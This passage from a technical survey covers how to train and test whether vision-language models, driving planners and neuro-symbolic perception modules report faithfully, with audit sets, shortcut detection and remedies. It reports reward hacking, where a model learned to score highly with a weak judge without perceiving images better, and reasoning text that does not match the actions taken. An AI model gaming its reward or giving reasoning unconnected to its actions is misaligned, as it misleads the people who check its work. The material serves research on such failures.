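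In the tests by Yang and colleagues, 34.4% of responses with at least one contradicted claim ended in the right answer, compared with 51.1% of responses whose claims were all supported. An answer-only reward would have reinforced those right answers along with the contradicted claims. The 17-point difference overstates how strongly training would discourage false claims, because difficult photos probably cause both false claims and wrong answers, whereas GRPO compares only responses to the same question.

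Yang and colleagues found that later claims in a model's reasoning were less reliable than earlier ones. The share of claims supported up to each point kept falling as the reasoning went on. Asking a model to reconsider its whole response improved answers for InternVL but made them worse for two other models.

There is less evidence on how false statements change during training. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on symbolic tasks such as sorting, with correct intermediate steps in the training data. Early in training, the models often gave the right answer after skipping steps or writing steps that contradicted it. Later, their steps agreed with their answers. Training rewarded correct steps throughout, so the result does not imply that training on answers alone would correct false steps.

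### Answers and steps in mathematics

Earlier work in mathematics also compared rewarding answers with rewarding steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on school-level word problems. In the answer-only version, the model wrote many solutions, and the researchers trained it to imitate those with the right answer, including any wrong steps they contained. In the step-based version, the model imitated solutions written by people.

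Some versions also used a reward model to choose among 96 solutions. It had learned only from whether the final answers were right.

| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers only | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
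| Reward model's scores | Reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The two kinds of training gave similar answer accuracy but very different steps. The best system combined human solutions with training on the reward model's scores. Only 3.4% of its right answers had a wrong step, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system. The raters often disagreed, so the 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if only one did.

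The last row of the table is surprising because this version had no labels for individual steps beyond five worked examples in its prompt. Uesato and colleagues found that the reward model agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the answer labels it had learned from. A plausible reason is that it learned from many problems, so a kind of step that usually leads to a wrong answer gets a low score even when the answer happens to be right. They warn that the effect may be specific to this dataset.

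### Adding a reward for perception

Work since 2025 has applied step-level rewards to a model's descriptions of images. Xiao and colleagues took correct solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, and extracted short statements about each figure, such as the length of a line. During training, they rewarded each response in proportion to how many of these statements a language model found in it. The table compares accuracy with and without this reward, keeping the rest of the method the same.

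| Benchmark | Without perception reward | With perception reward |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 73.6 | 74.2 |
| MathVerse | 53.0 | 54.3 |
| MathVision | 27.6 | 28.6 |
| WeMath | 70.4 | 72.0 |
| MMMU | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| MMMU-Pro | 40.1 | 42.4 |
| MMStar | 63.5 | 64.5 |
| EMMA | 27.9 | 27.5 |

The average gain is 1.4 points. The paper's text says that removing the reward lowers accuracy on every benchmark, but on EMMA accuracy was slightly higher without it.

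Varying the weight of the perception reward between 0.1 and 0.9 made little difference, largely because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all responses to a question are right, only their perception scores differ, and the division cancels the weight. Even a small perception reward therefore provides a signal on questions where the answer reward provides none.

The quality of the judge mattered much more. With a judge of only 7 billion parameters, the perception reward rose quickly, but the trained model scored below the untrained one on MathVerse (46.1 against 47.4) and MathVision. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which the model learned to earn high scores from the judge without perceiving images more accurately. The reward is also designed to count the true statements in a response without directly penalising additional false ones.

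Other methods differ in how closely their rewards are tied to the image:

- *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) uses a checklist of simple factual questions about the image. If the list included the colour of the traffic light, a model that saw red would lose reward.
- *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) rewards a description if the model can derive the right answer from it without the image. "The light is red" would pass, because it leads to "stop". A description could also pass by leaking the answer.
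- *PDCR* (2026) rewards steps that increase the model's confidence in the right answer, and scales the reward separately for perception and reasoning. It reports better benchmark results than answer-only rewards, but a false red light could raise confidence in "stop" too.

Correcting false descriptions after training has had mixed effects on answer accuracy. Uppaal and colleagues used a second model to find false descriptions and had ThinkLite-VL rewrite them. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the detector, false descriptions fell from 8.4% to 1.7%, and answer accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.7%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, they fell to 2.1%, but accuracy also fell, to 32.0%.

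Yang and colleagues gave three models evidence from a detector and asked them to revise their reasoning from the earliest claim it contradicted. Each model's average accuracy rose, by between 4 and 12 points. The evidence added new information about the image, so more truthful reasoning may not account for the whole gain. Yang and colleagues also tested the correction method of Li and colleagues, who had reported no loss of accuracy, and found that average accuracy fell for all three models, by between 1 and 4.5 points.

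### A driving planner rewarded for consistent reasoning

Vision-language-action models produce movements instead of answers. A driving model of this kind may describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre, name it, and then output a path. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of Alpamayo, an open driving model, before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. The path often improved even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

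Foutter and colleagues distinguish two meanings of faithful reasoning. Mechanistic faithfulness requires the car's path to depend on the image only through the written steps. If someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, even if the image supports keeping the lane. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the observed text and path be consistent. Li and colleagues instead call reasoning "behaviourally" faithful when it matches how the model reached its output, and "perceptually" faithful when it agrees with the image.

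The behavioural test has five checks. The description must fit the image, the justification must fit the description, and the manoeuvre must fit the justification. The path must fit both the manoeuvre and the justification. Passing all five doesn't establish mechanistic faithfulness, because a planner could write consistent text but compute its path separately.

The paper also argues that every mechanistically faithful planner must pass the check against the image, but this requires the extra assumption that each step follows correctly from the one before. A planner that stops because it mistakes a pedestrian for a red light meets the causal definition but fails the check. In the terms applied to perception modules, its description is used but unfaithful.

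Checking the causal definition requires changing the text and observing the path, which is impractical to do throughout training. Foutter and colleagues therefore trained a critic called Pinocchio to estimate the probability $c_j$ that a response passes check $j$. The planner's reward is, apart from a term for format,

$$-\,\text{path error} + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \log c_j$$

The logarithm makes one clear contradiction expensive. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, while a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6.

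Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the critic's training labels. On 100 responses that four people had also labelled, Gemini agreed with the majority in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. The critic's balanced accuracy against held-out labels was 87% overall and 81% for the check against the image.

The researchers trained planners on about 100,000 American driving scenes and tested them on about 20,000 German ones:

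| Reward | Path error | All five checks passed | Description fits image | Justification fits path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 6.12 | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Path error only | 4.17 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Agreement with expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Text that helps predict the path | 5.55 | 25.0% | 45.7% | 38.0% |
| Path error and critic | 4.32 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

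Rewarding only the path made the reasoning more consistent, but mainly in the steps close to the action. The justification matched the path 16 percentage points more often, while the description matched the image only 4 points more often, and almost half the descriptions still did not match it.

The critic produced the most consistent responses, but path error was about 4% higher than with the path reward alone. Comparison with expert reasoning worked better for the descriptions. Rewarding text for helping to predict the path did not make it more truthful, so other methods that judge a description by its usefulness may have the same problem.

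Gemini also scored these results, so the planner may partly have learned, through the critic, to produce plans that Gemini scores highly. The human comparison makes it unlikely that this explains the whole gain, but people did not score the final planners on the German scenes.

Foutter and colleagues also used Gemini to add hazards, such as a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. The critic-trained planner responded appropriately in both text and path in about five scenes (7.6%), against three (4.5%) for the planner trained on path error alone. These numbers are too small to establish a benefit. The critic-trained planner's path was appropriate in 31.8% of the scenes, but its text was appropriate in only 18.2%, so in at least nine scenes the path suited the hazard although the text did not. Some of these may be coincidences, but one would expect this pattern if the image still affected the path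 without passing through the written reasoning.

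## Testing whether a trained module is faithful

Whether a module reports a digit or a sentence, a developer can't tell from its task score alone if the report is true. To find out, the developer needs extra information, such as the true values for some inputs, a comparison with other modules trained on the same task, or results under conditions that differ from training. A small labelled sample is a sensible first test because it is usually the easiest to run and interpret.

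### A labelled audit set

An audit set is a collection of inputs labelled with the intended quantity and used only for testing. Labelling 300 digits takes minutes. Labelling 300 dashcam frames for 21 concepts takes 6,300 judgements, about 2% of the work of labelling the 16,000 training frames used in the driving experiments.

The inputs should be independent random samples of those the module will receive in use. Three hundred consecutive frames from one drive show nearly the same street, so they provide much less evidence than 300 frames from different drives.

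The developer then counts how often the module reports each value for each true value. Take MNIST-Half, the task with the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. One of its two shortcuts reads 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3. With twenty pictures of each digit, this module would produce the following table:

| True digit | Reported 0 | Reported 1 | Reported 2 | Reported 3 | Reported 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
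| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

A faithful module would have all its counts on the diagonal of the table, but this one has merged 2 and 4. An average score would hide this, as it hid the misread 2s in Marconato and colleagues' experiment on products of digits.

If a module outputs several concepts, a separate table for each may not show how the module confuses them with one another. The rows and columns of a single table can instead stand for combinations of concepts, such as "pedestrian, no red light". A table of every combination of all 21 driving concepts would be far too large, so the developer has to pick a few concepts that matter for the same action.

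Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, introduced a measure of how far a module merges values:

$$\text{collapse} = 1 - \frac{p}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of values, or combinations of values, in the table, and $p$ is how many of them the module reports at least once. The module above never reports a 4, so its collapse is $1 - 4/5 = 0.2$. If a driving module reports every pedestrian as a red light, it reports only two of the four combinations of pedestrian and red light, so its collapse is 0.5.

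A module that only swaps values still uses all of them, so its collapse is zero, the same as for a perfect module, even if every reading is wrong. The measure is also sensitive to stray errors. If the module above reported a 4 for a single badly written 3, its collapse would drop from 0.2 to zero. Collapse therefore can't replace the table, but it is a useful summary when there are too many combinations to inspect.

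### How many labels are enough

Suppose the module makes no errors on $n$ random inputs. If its true error rate were $e$, the probability of this would be $(1-e)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 inputs with no errors, the limit is 0.99%. A sample with some errors is still useful, but the limit is higher, at about 2.6% for three errors in 300.

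This limit applies to the average error rate over all inputs, not to the error rate for each value. If the sample contains only three pictures of a 7, all read correctly, the same formula gives an upper limit of 63% on the error rate for sevens. A value that makes up 1% of the inputs is missing from a random sample of 300 about 5% of the time, leaving no evidence about it. This is a serious weakness for quantities like "pedestrian present", which may be rare and matter most when they are true.

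A developer would need about 300 pictures of each of the ten digits, or 3,000 in total, to get a limit of 1% for each digit. Detecting a shortcut takes far fewer, because a shortcut usually misreads nearly every picture of some digit. A reader that makes random mistakes on 1% of pictures has a one-in-a-million chance of misreading all three pictures of a given digit. Three pictures of each digit, 30 in all, are enough to expose a systematic misreading, though not to show that a reader is 99% accurate. The developer may want both a random sample to estimate the error rate in use and a sample with a few examples of every digit.

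### Comparing modules without labels

If nobody can label the intended quantity, a developer can train several modules on the same task from different random starting points and, once they all do well on it, compare their outputs on the same inputs. This multiplies the compute needed for training but requires no new labels.

If the task determines the quantity, all modules that reach the best task loss must agree. If two of them consistently read the same digit differently, at least one is wrong, although the comparison can't show which. Some disagreement on badly written digits is normal, but disagreement on nearly every picture of a 3 means that the task doesn't determine how a 3 should be read.

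The overview of the field by Marconato and colleagues suggests averaging the modules' probabilities and computing the entropy of the result, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. The entropy can be high because the modules disagree or because each one is unsure. These two parts can be separated:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} H(p_j) + \frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} \mathrm{KL}(p_j \,\|\, \bar p)$$

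Here $p_j$ is module $j$'s prediction, $\bar p$ is the average prediction of all $r$ modules, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term is the modules' own uncertainty and the second is their disagreement. If there are two modules, one certain of a 3 and the other of a 5, the first term is zero and the second is one bit.

Agreement is much weaker evidence. If a task has two solutions and training finds each half the time, two modules agree half the time and five modules agree one time in sixteen. Training more modules makes chance agreement less likely, but it doesn't help if training strongly favours one solution. For example, the Semantic Loss runs in the experiment with three sums would have agreed almost perfectly on the wrong reading. Modules that start from the same pretrained network may also agree because they share its biases.

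### Making a module uncertain where the task leaves it free

A module that has learned a shortcut is usually highly confident in its readings. On MNIST-Half, DeepProbLog got at least 90% of the answers right but only about 43% of the digits. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) tries to make a module less confident about concepts that the task can't distinguish. If a pedestrian and a red light are interchangeable for the task, the module should give each a substantial probability but remain confident about a green light.

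BEARS trains a group of modules one after another and averages their predictions. Each new module $t$ is trained to maximise

$$\log P_t(y) + \gamma_1\, \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_t \,\Big\|\, \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j\Big) + \gamma_2\, H(p_t)$$

The first term rewards the right final answer, the second rewards readings that differ from those of the earlier modules, and the third rewards uncertainty within the new module. The weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set the balance between these terms. If the weights are small enough and the task allows only one reading, a module that disagrees with the earlier ones loses more on the first term than it gains on the second. The modules can learn different readings without making the answers less accurate when the task allows several.

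The usual measure of success is calibration error. It groups predictions by their confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. A module that is 95% sure of its readings but right only 43% of the time has a gap of 52 percentage points. The table shows the gaps on MNIST-Half for DeepProbLog alone, for an ordinary ensemble and for BEARS with five modules:

| Method | Digits, familiar sums | Digits, unseen sums | Answers, familiar sums | Answers, unseen sums |
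|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 69 | 87 | 2 | 92 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 64 | 77 | 1 | 83 |
| BEARS | 37 | 38 | 9 | 39 |

(With 43% of single digits right, overconfidence alone could hardly give a gap of 69 points, so the digit columns probably score both digits of a pair together.)

DeepProbLog's confidence in its answers on familiar sums was almost perfectly calibrated, so it did not reveal that the digits were wrong. The ordinary ensemble helped little, because its training did not push its members towards different readings that fit the task. BEARS roughly halved the gap for the digits to 37 points, which is still a lot of overconfidence.

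On the BDD-OIA driving scenes, BEARS with twenty modules reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 84 to 58 points for all concepts together, and from 75 to 14 points for the concepts that decide between driving on and stopping. A module with a small gap can still recognise these concepts poorly if its confidence is also low.

Marconato and colleagues found that if the weights are too low, all the modules tend to learn the same shortcut, and if the weights are too high, the modules may solve the task badly. BEARS can also be uncertain about digits that the task determines. On MNIST-Half it was uncertain about every digit except 0. Marconato and colleagues count this as correct, but the sum 0 + 1 = 1 also determines the 1, as they note in their appendix, so BEARS should not have been uncertain about the 1.

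Two later methods need only one module. NeSyDM, by van Krieken and colleagues, starts with every value hidden and reveals them in steps, so later values can depend on earlier ones. It can therefore represent that a scene contains either a pedestrian or a red light without specifying which, while a module with independent outputs can't. The other method, by Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, takes an ordinary trained module and averages its probabilities over all renamings of the values that never change the answer. For example, if swapping 1 and 2 never changes the answer, and the module gives a picture a probability of 0.9 of being a 1 and 0.1 of being a 2, the average is 0.5 for each.

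They compared the methods on single digits from 0 to 5. The training label showed only whether the digit was 0, one of {1, 2}, or one of {3, 4, 5}, so the task determined the 0 and nothing else. The gaps are again in percentage points:

| Method | Answers right | Gap for the 0 | Gap for the other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary module | 99.6% | 0.2 | 58.8 |
| BEARS, five modules | 99.7% | 0.7 | 10.2 |
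| NeSyDM, ten times the training | 99.7% | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Averaging over renamings | 99.6% | 0.4 | 1.3 |

With more pressure for diversity, BEARS's answer accuracy fell to 68% and the gap for the 0 rose to 66 points.

Averaging did best and took almost no extra computation, but it had a large advantage because the researchers gave it the correct list of renamings. BEARS and NeSyDM had to find the ambiguity through training. Averaging also covers only one-to-one renamings. MNIST-Half has two shortcuts, but no one-to-one renaming preserves its sums, so averaging would change nothing there. Researchers could find both shortcuts before training by counting the readings that fit the sums.

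These methods identify outputs that a user shouldn't trust, but they don't correct the wrong ones. High confidence is still weak evidence that an output is faithful, for the same reason that agreement between modules is.

### Trying unseen combinations

Many shortcuts work only because the training data lack certain combinations of values. To find these shortcuts, a developer can test the system on the missing combinations. The test requires labels for the final answers but not for the intended quantity.

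On MNIST-Half, all three systems that Marconato and colleagues tested got at least 90% of familiar sums right, but almost none of the sums for new pairs of the same digits. The modules read about 40% of the digits correctly in both cases, but their errors cancelled out in the familiar sums and not in the new ones. With either of the two shortcuts, 1 + 1 is the only unseen pair that gives the right sum.

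The test misses shortcuts that the rule itself allows. For example, a module that swaps 0 and 1 still gets every exclusive-or right, whichever combinations it sees. A module can also fail the test without having learned a shortcut. If it reads the whole image at once, it may never have learned to handle new combinations. The error may also come from the downstream part, if that part is learned.

New combinations are easy to make with digits. The rsbench collection by Bortolotti and colleagues includes programs that generate them for every task except BDD-OIA, which consists of real recordings. For driving, a developer would have to search for rare scenes, stage them or simulate them. The module may also fail on simulated scenes because they look different from real ones.

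### Reusing the module under a second rule

When new combinations aren't enough, the developer can keep the module and change the rule. The emergency rule for ambulances works as a test because it treats pedestrians and red lights differently. An annotator could label each existing dashcam frame by whether an ambulance could drive on, which takes one judgement per frame instead of 21.

The second rule has to distinguish the values that the first lets the module confuse. The overview by Marconato and colleagues illustrates this with the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Also asking whether the first digit is larger than the second doesn't rule out every shortcut, because a module that reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6 still gets both sums and both comparisons right.

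The overview recommends the product as a better second task and wrongly states that only the correct reading then fits. The product rules out the reading above, since 3 × 6 isn't 20, but a module that swaps 4 and 5 still gets both the sum and the product right. The comparison would expose that swap, because the module would report that the 4 is larger than the 5. The developer therefore needs both the product and the comparison here.

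The value of passing a test under a second rule therefore depends on which rule is used. The test is most useful if the developer already knows which rule the module will be reused with and chooses that one.

### Replacing the output with the true value

The last test is to replace the module's output with the true value, run the downstream part, and compare the final answer with the original one. The developer can use the audit set again if it also has labels for the final answers.

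If the answers improve, the module's errors affect the final answer, and better perception would improve the task score. The size of the improvement shows how much the score could rise.

If the answers stay the same, there are three possible reasons. The module may already output the true value, which the table from the audit set would show. It may output a wrong value that leads to the same answer, as a shortcut does. Or the downstream part may not use the output. To check for the last, the developer can insert a value that should change the answer. If the answer still doesn't change, the downstream part isn't causally using the output for that input. Blanking the cameras of the driving planner VAD was a cruder test of the same kind.

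If the answers get worse, the downstream part depends on something other than the true value. A learned downstream part may have adapted to renamed or merged values, as in the parity experiment, or it may rely on leakage, which the true values don't contain. If the downstream part is a fixed rule, the rule may be wrong for the task and the module may have learned to compensate, as the shop's demand forecast did.

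If the downstream network is learned, the true values can also lower the score because of their format. A network trained on probabilities such as 0.93 may respond badly to an exact 1. The developer can check this by rounding the module's own outputs to definite values. If rounding alone lowers the score as much, the loss comes from removing the decimals, which either carried hidden information or were needed by the network as part of its input. The lower score is then not evidence that the module has renamed its values.

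If the module reports several values, the developer should replace them with the correct values one at a time as well as all together. When the fixed rule is correct, replacing every value gives the right answer whether the module is faithful or uses a shortcut. Replacing only one can expose two errors that cancel out. Take the driving module that reports a pedestrian as a red light, in a frame with a pedestrian and a green light. If the developer corrects both values, the car still stops. If the developer corrects only the light, the module's output contains neither hazard and the car drives on. When the rule is correct and one correction makes the answer worse, another reported value must also be wrong.

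### A reader that has swapped 3 and 5

Suppose a developer trains a digit reader using only the sums of pairs of digits as labels. In the training data, 3 appears only with 5 and 5 only with 3, while the other eight digits appear in every possible pair with one another. The sums fully determine the readings of those eight digits, but the readings of 3 and 5 only have to add up to 8, so nine pairs of readings fit the data. In this example, the module has learned to read 3 as 5 and 5 as 3, and it reads all the other digits correctly.

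| Test | Result | Exposes the swap? |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of familiar pairs | All correct | No |
| Three labelled pictures of each digit | Every 3 read as 5, every 5 as 3 | Yes |
| Collapse | 0 | No |
| Comparison with four more modules | Probably disagreement on 3 and 5 | Shows the ambiguity, not which module is wrong |
| Sums of unseen pairs | All 34 wrong | Yes |
| Products of familiar pairs | All correct | No |
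| First digit minus second, familiar pairs | 3 − 5 gives 2 instead of −2 | Yes |
| Both digits replaced by the true ones | Sums still correct | No |
| One digit replaced by the true one | 3 + 5 gives 6 or 10 | Yes |

A random audit set would also work if all digits were equally common in use, since the reader would misread about 60 of 300 pictures. But if 3 and 5 together made up only 1% of the inputs, one such audit set in twenty would contain neither digit, and the reader would pass without an error.

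The four extra modules might not disagree, because training may favour one of the nine readings. BEARS would make disagreement more likely, but it would also train a new group of modules. Like the ordinary comparison, it would therefore test the task more than this reader.

Without any digit labels, the developer could still find the swap from the unseen sums. Each 3 makes a sum too high by two and each 5 makes it too low by two, so 3 + 2 gives 7, 5 + 2 gives 5, and 3 + 3 gives 10. Anyone who looks at a few failed examples can see which digits they share.

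## Adding labels and constraints that restore the meaning

A lookup table can correct a perception module that has only swapped 3 and 5. If the module gives two digits the same label, the developer has to change the training so that only the intended reading of the digits reaches the best loss, and then help training find that reading. Even when a remedy rules out every shortcut in theory, training may still not find the intended reading.

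The two sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 are a small test case for the remedies. If one reader handles every image, 60 readings fit both sums. The table shows how many still fit after each addition, counted by hand:

| Added to the two sums | Readings that fit | A shortcut that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | All four digits wrong |
| A penalty for merging digits | 36 | 4 and 5 swapped |
| Whether the first digit is larger | 15 | 2, 3, 4, 5 read as 1, 4, 3, 6 |
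| The product | 4 | 4 and 5 swapped |
| The product and the comparison | 1 | None |
| The first digit minus the second | 1 | None |
| A label for the 4 | 6 | 2 and 3 swapped |
| Labels for the 4 and the 3 | 1 | None |

In the rows with labels, we assume the reader treats every picture of a 4 like the labelled one, which an ordinary network may not do.

### A second task

Suppose the reader reports $c$ for a 4 and $d$ for a 5. The sum requires $c + d = 9$, and the comparison requires $c$ to be smaller than $d$, because 4 is smaller than 5. Five pairs qualify: 0 and 9, 1 and 8, 2 and 7, 3 and 6, and 4 and 5. For the other image pair, the reader's values for 3 and 2 must sum to 5, and its value for 3 must be larger, which leaves 3 and 2, 4 and 1, or 5 and 0. That makes 5 × 3 = 15 readings, of which 14 are shortcuts.

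With the product instead, $c + d = 9$ and $cd = 20$, so $c$ and $d$ are the two solutions of

$$t^2 - 9t + 20 = (t-4)(t-5) = 0$$

The reader must therefore use the values 4 and 5, but in either order. The same holds for 2 and 3, so 2 × 2 = 4 readings fit. Adding another task that ignores order, such as the sum of the squares, would not help. The comparison determines the order for both pairs. With the difference $c - d = -1$, the product is not needed to determine the values.

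Sum and product together were enough in the earlier experiment because its pairs (0 and 1, 0 and 2, 1 and 3) overlap. A reader that swapped 0 and 1 would have to read 2 as 1 to get the sum 0 + 2 right, but its product for that pair would then be 1 instead of 0.

A second task requires one more answer per example. For digits, this may save no labeling work, since an annotator who can give both the sum and the difference has already read the digits. The method is worthwhile when the second answer is already on record or is much easier to give than the intermediate labels. Marconato and colleagues warn in their overview that there may be no natural second task that removes every shortcut.

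### An extra rule

A developer can also forbid combinations of outputs that never occur. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding to the driving rules that a traffic light never shows red and green together. Suppose a pedestrian crosses while the light is green. A module that classifies pedestrians as red lights would output both red and green, which violates the rule and raises the module's loss.

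This works only if the training data include pedestrians at green lights. The module must also detect the green light independently of the pedestrian. If it processes the whole scene jointly, it can report a red light instead of a green one whenever someone is crossing, and the car will still stop correctly.

An extra rule requires no labels, but whoever writes it must know which concepts the module could confuse and which true statement would separate them. Digit addition has no further rule to add, because its rule is already complete. The overview lists no experiment with extra rules on any of its benchmark tasks, so their practical value is unknown.

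### Processing each object separately

If the module processes each object separately, how it classifies one object can't depend on the others. In full digit addition, this ruled out almost all the wrong ways to classify the digits. In exclusive-or, it ruled out all of them except swapping 0 and 1. The method can't rule out a consistent renaming like this swap, because the module can apply it to each object separately. It needs no labels, and it reduces the data the module needs because every object trains the same network.

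Processing objects separately requires finding them first. Digit images are already cropped, but a street scene needs bounding boxes from annotators or a detector, and the detector's mistakes then affect training. Some concepts, such as whether the road ahead is clear, don't belong to any one object. According to the overview, separate processing also did not prevent all shortcuts in Kandinsky scenes of coloured shapes.

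### Penalties for merging values

Reconstruction adds a second network, the decoder, which is trained to redraw the input from the module's output. Consider a pixel that is white (1) in every 3 and black (0) in every 5. If the module reports both digits as 4, the decoder receives the same input for both. With equally many 3s and 5s, the output that minimizes squared error is a grey of 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25 on every image. If the module swaps 3 and 5, the decoder learns to draw a 3 when it receives a 5 and the reverse, so the error on this pixel is zero. Because the decoder is learned, it can work with any names for the digits as long as they are distinct.

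Even when reconstruction is used, whether it prevents the model from merging two digits depends on what else the decoder receives. Handwriting varies, so the decoder needs information about style as well as the digit to produce a sharp copy. If a separate style output can carry enough information to tell a 3 from a 5, the digit output can merge them without making the copy worse. Marconato and colleagues consider reconstruction impractical for street scenes without object boxes or outlines, since the decoder would also have to redraw the whole background.

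Contrastive learning has much the same effect and is easier to train. It trains the module to give the same output for two altered copies of one picture, such as a digit shifted or slightly turned, and different outputs for different pictures. The alterations must not change the meaning, as turning a 6 upside down would. With ten equally common digits, about one in ten pairs of different pictures shows the same digit, and the method wrongly pushes their outputs apart. The overview gives no guarantee for this method and lists no tests of it on the benchmark tasks.

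An entropy term needs no labels. It averages the module's predictions over a batch of inputs and rewards the average for being spread out. Ten equally used digits have an entropy of 3.3 bits, while three have 1.6, so the term discourages the three-digit solutions that earlier experiments often found. It doesn't discourage solutions that swap two digits, because a swap leaves the entropy unchanged. It can also push the module to overreport rare concepts. If 1% of scenes contain a pedestrian, the entropy is still highest when the module reports one in half of all scenes.

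Smoothing limits how confident any single prediction can be. This rules out definite shortcuts but still allows mixtures. For the sum 8, a joint reader can give probability one half each to (2, 6) and (1, 7), and the answer is still certain. Smoothing also penalises confident correct readings, so it works against labels and reconstruction, which reward definite outputs.

### Why removing every shortcut may not be enough

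*Right for the Right Reasons* compares several of these remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, the restricted addition task with 35 shortcuts. Only one of the 35 gives each of the ten digits a different reading. It adds 5 to every digit, modulo 10, so 0 is read as 5 and 6 as 1. In theory, reconstruction plus a label for any one digit would therefore leave only the correct reading.

The paper used labels for every 4 and every 9, which are enough even without reconstruction. Once 4 is fixed, 4 + 6 = 10 determines 6, 4 + 8 = 12 determines 8, and the remaining sums determine 0 and 2. The 9 does the same for the odd digits. The table gives F1 scores for the digits, out of 100:

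| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reconstruction | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Entropy | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| Reconstruction and labels | 1 | 46 | 10 |
| Entropy and labels | 96 | 31 | 98 |
| All three | 98 | 35 | 95 |

With the labels alone, only the correct reading remained possible, but none of the systems found it. The Semantic Loss score of 22 is about what two correct digits out of ten would give, so combining the labels with the sums apparently did not teach the system the other eight. Adding the entropy term completely changed the result for two of the systems, probably because it discouraged solutions that use only a few digits. According to the paper, only the combination of all three comes close to its own method, but its figures show that entropy and labels were enough for DeepProbLog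 and Logic Tensor Networks.

### One labelled example per value

Direct labels can remove both swaps and merged values, because the loss then includes the intended quantity directly. Whether a few labels are enough depends on the network. A flexible network can fit the labelled pictures and still get the rest wrong. If it predicts several concepts jointly, it can also be right on the labelled combinations and wrong on the others, so in the worst case someone would have to label every combination.

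*Right for the Right Reasons* uses labelled pictures as anchors, or prototypes, to prevent this. A network turns each picture into a point in an abstract space. The prototype $m_v$ for a value $v$ is the average of the points for its labelled examples, and the probability that a new picture with point $z$ shows $v$ depends on the distance between the two:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert z - m_v\rVert^2)}{\sum_{u} \exp(-\lVert z - m_u\rVert^2)}$$

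If the squared distances to the prototypes for 3, 5 and 8 are 1, 2 and 5, the probabilities are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The network then trains on the sums as usual, and if more than one labelled example is available, it also learns to classify them. Even a barely trained network tends to place similar pictures near each other, so the prototypes are likely to favour the right reading from the start. Training then tends to reinforce whichever reading was more probable early on.

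The comparison below uses one labelled picture per value. The pretrained networks were also trained on more than 150 altered copies of the labelled pictures. Scores are F1 for digits or for shapes and colours, given for DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, in that order.

| Use of the labels | MNIST-EvenOdd | Kand-Logic (coloured shapes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 / 4 / 5 | 25 / 20 / 22 |
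| Pretraining, then task only | 55 / 42 / 39 | 91 / 90 / 90 |
| Prototypes | 96 / 98 / 95 | 94 / 92 / 90 |

Prototypes helped most with handwriting, where one example has to represent many different-looking pictures. Pretraining did almost as well as prototypes on the coloured shapes, which look nearly identical each time.

The paper proves that one label per value removes as many shortcuts as labelling every occurrence, provided that all pictures of a value lie closest to the same prototype. The result depends mostly on that assumption, which already excludes a network that reads one 3 correctly and the next one wrongly. If a value has no labelled example, the method places its prototype at random near the others. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's score fell from 94 to 65 with one unlabelled value and to 42 with two.

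The high scores have also been hard to reproduce. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, ran the Semantic Loss version ten times on MNIST-EvenOdd. Average digit accuracy was 85%, with a standard deviation of 17 points, compared with 98% and 1 point in the original paper. They attribute the spread to runs that ended in shortcuts.

Their own method, soft symbol grounding with prototypes, stores readings that satisfy the rule before training begins. For each example it keeps several stored readings with the right answer and gives reading $j$ the weight

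$$w_j = \frac{p(c_j)^{1/\gamma}}{\sum_l p(c_l)^{1/\gamma}}$$

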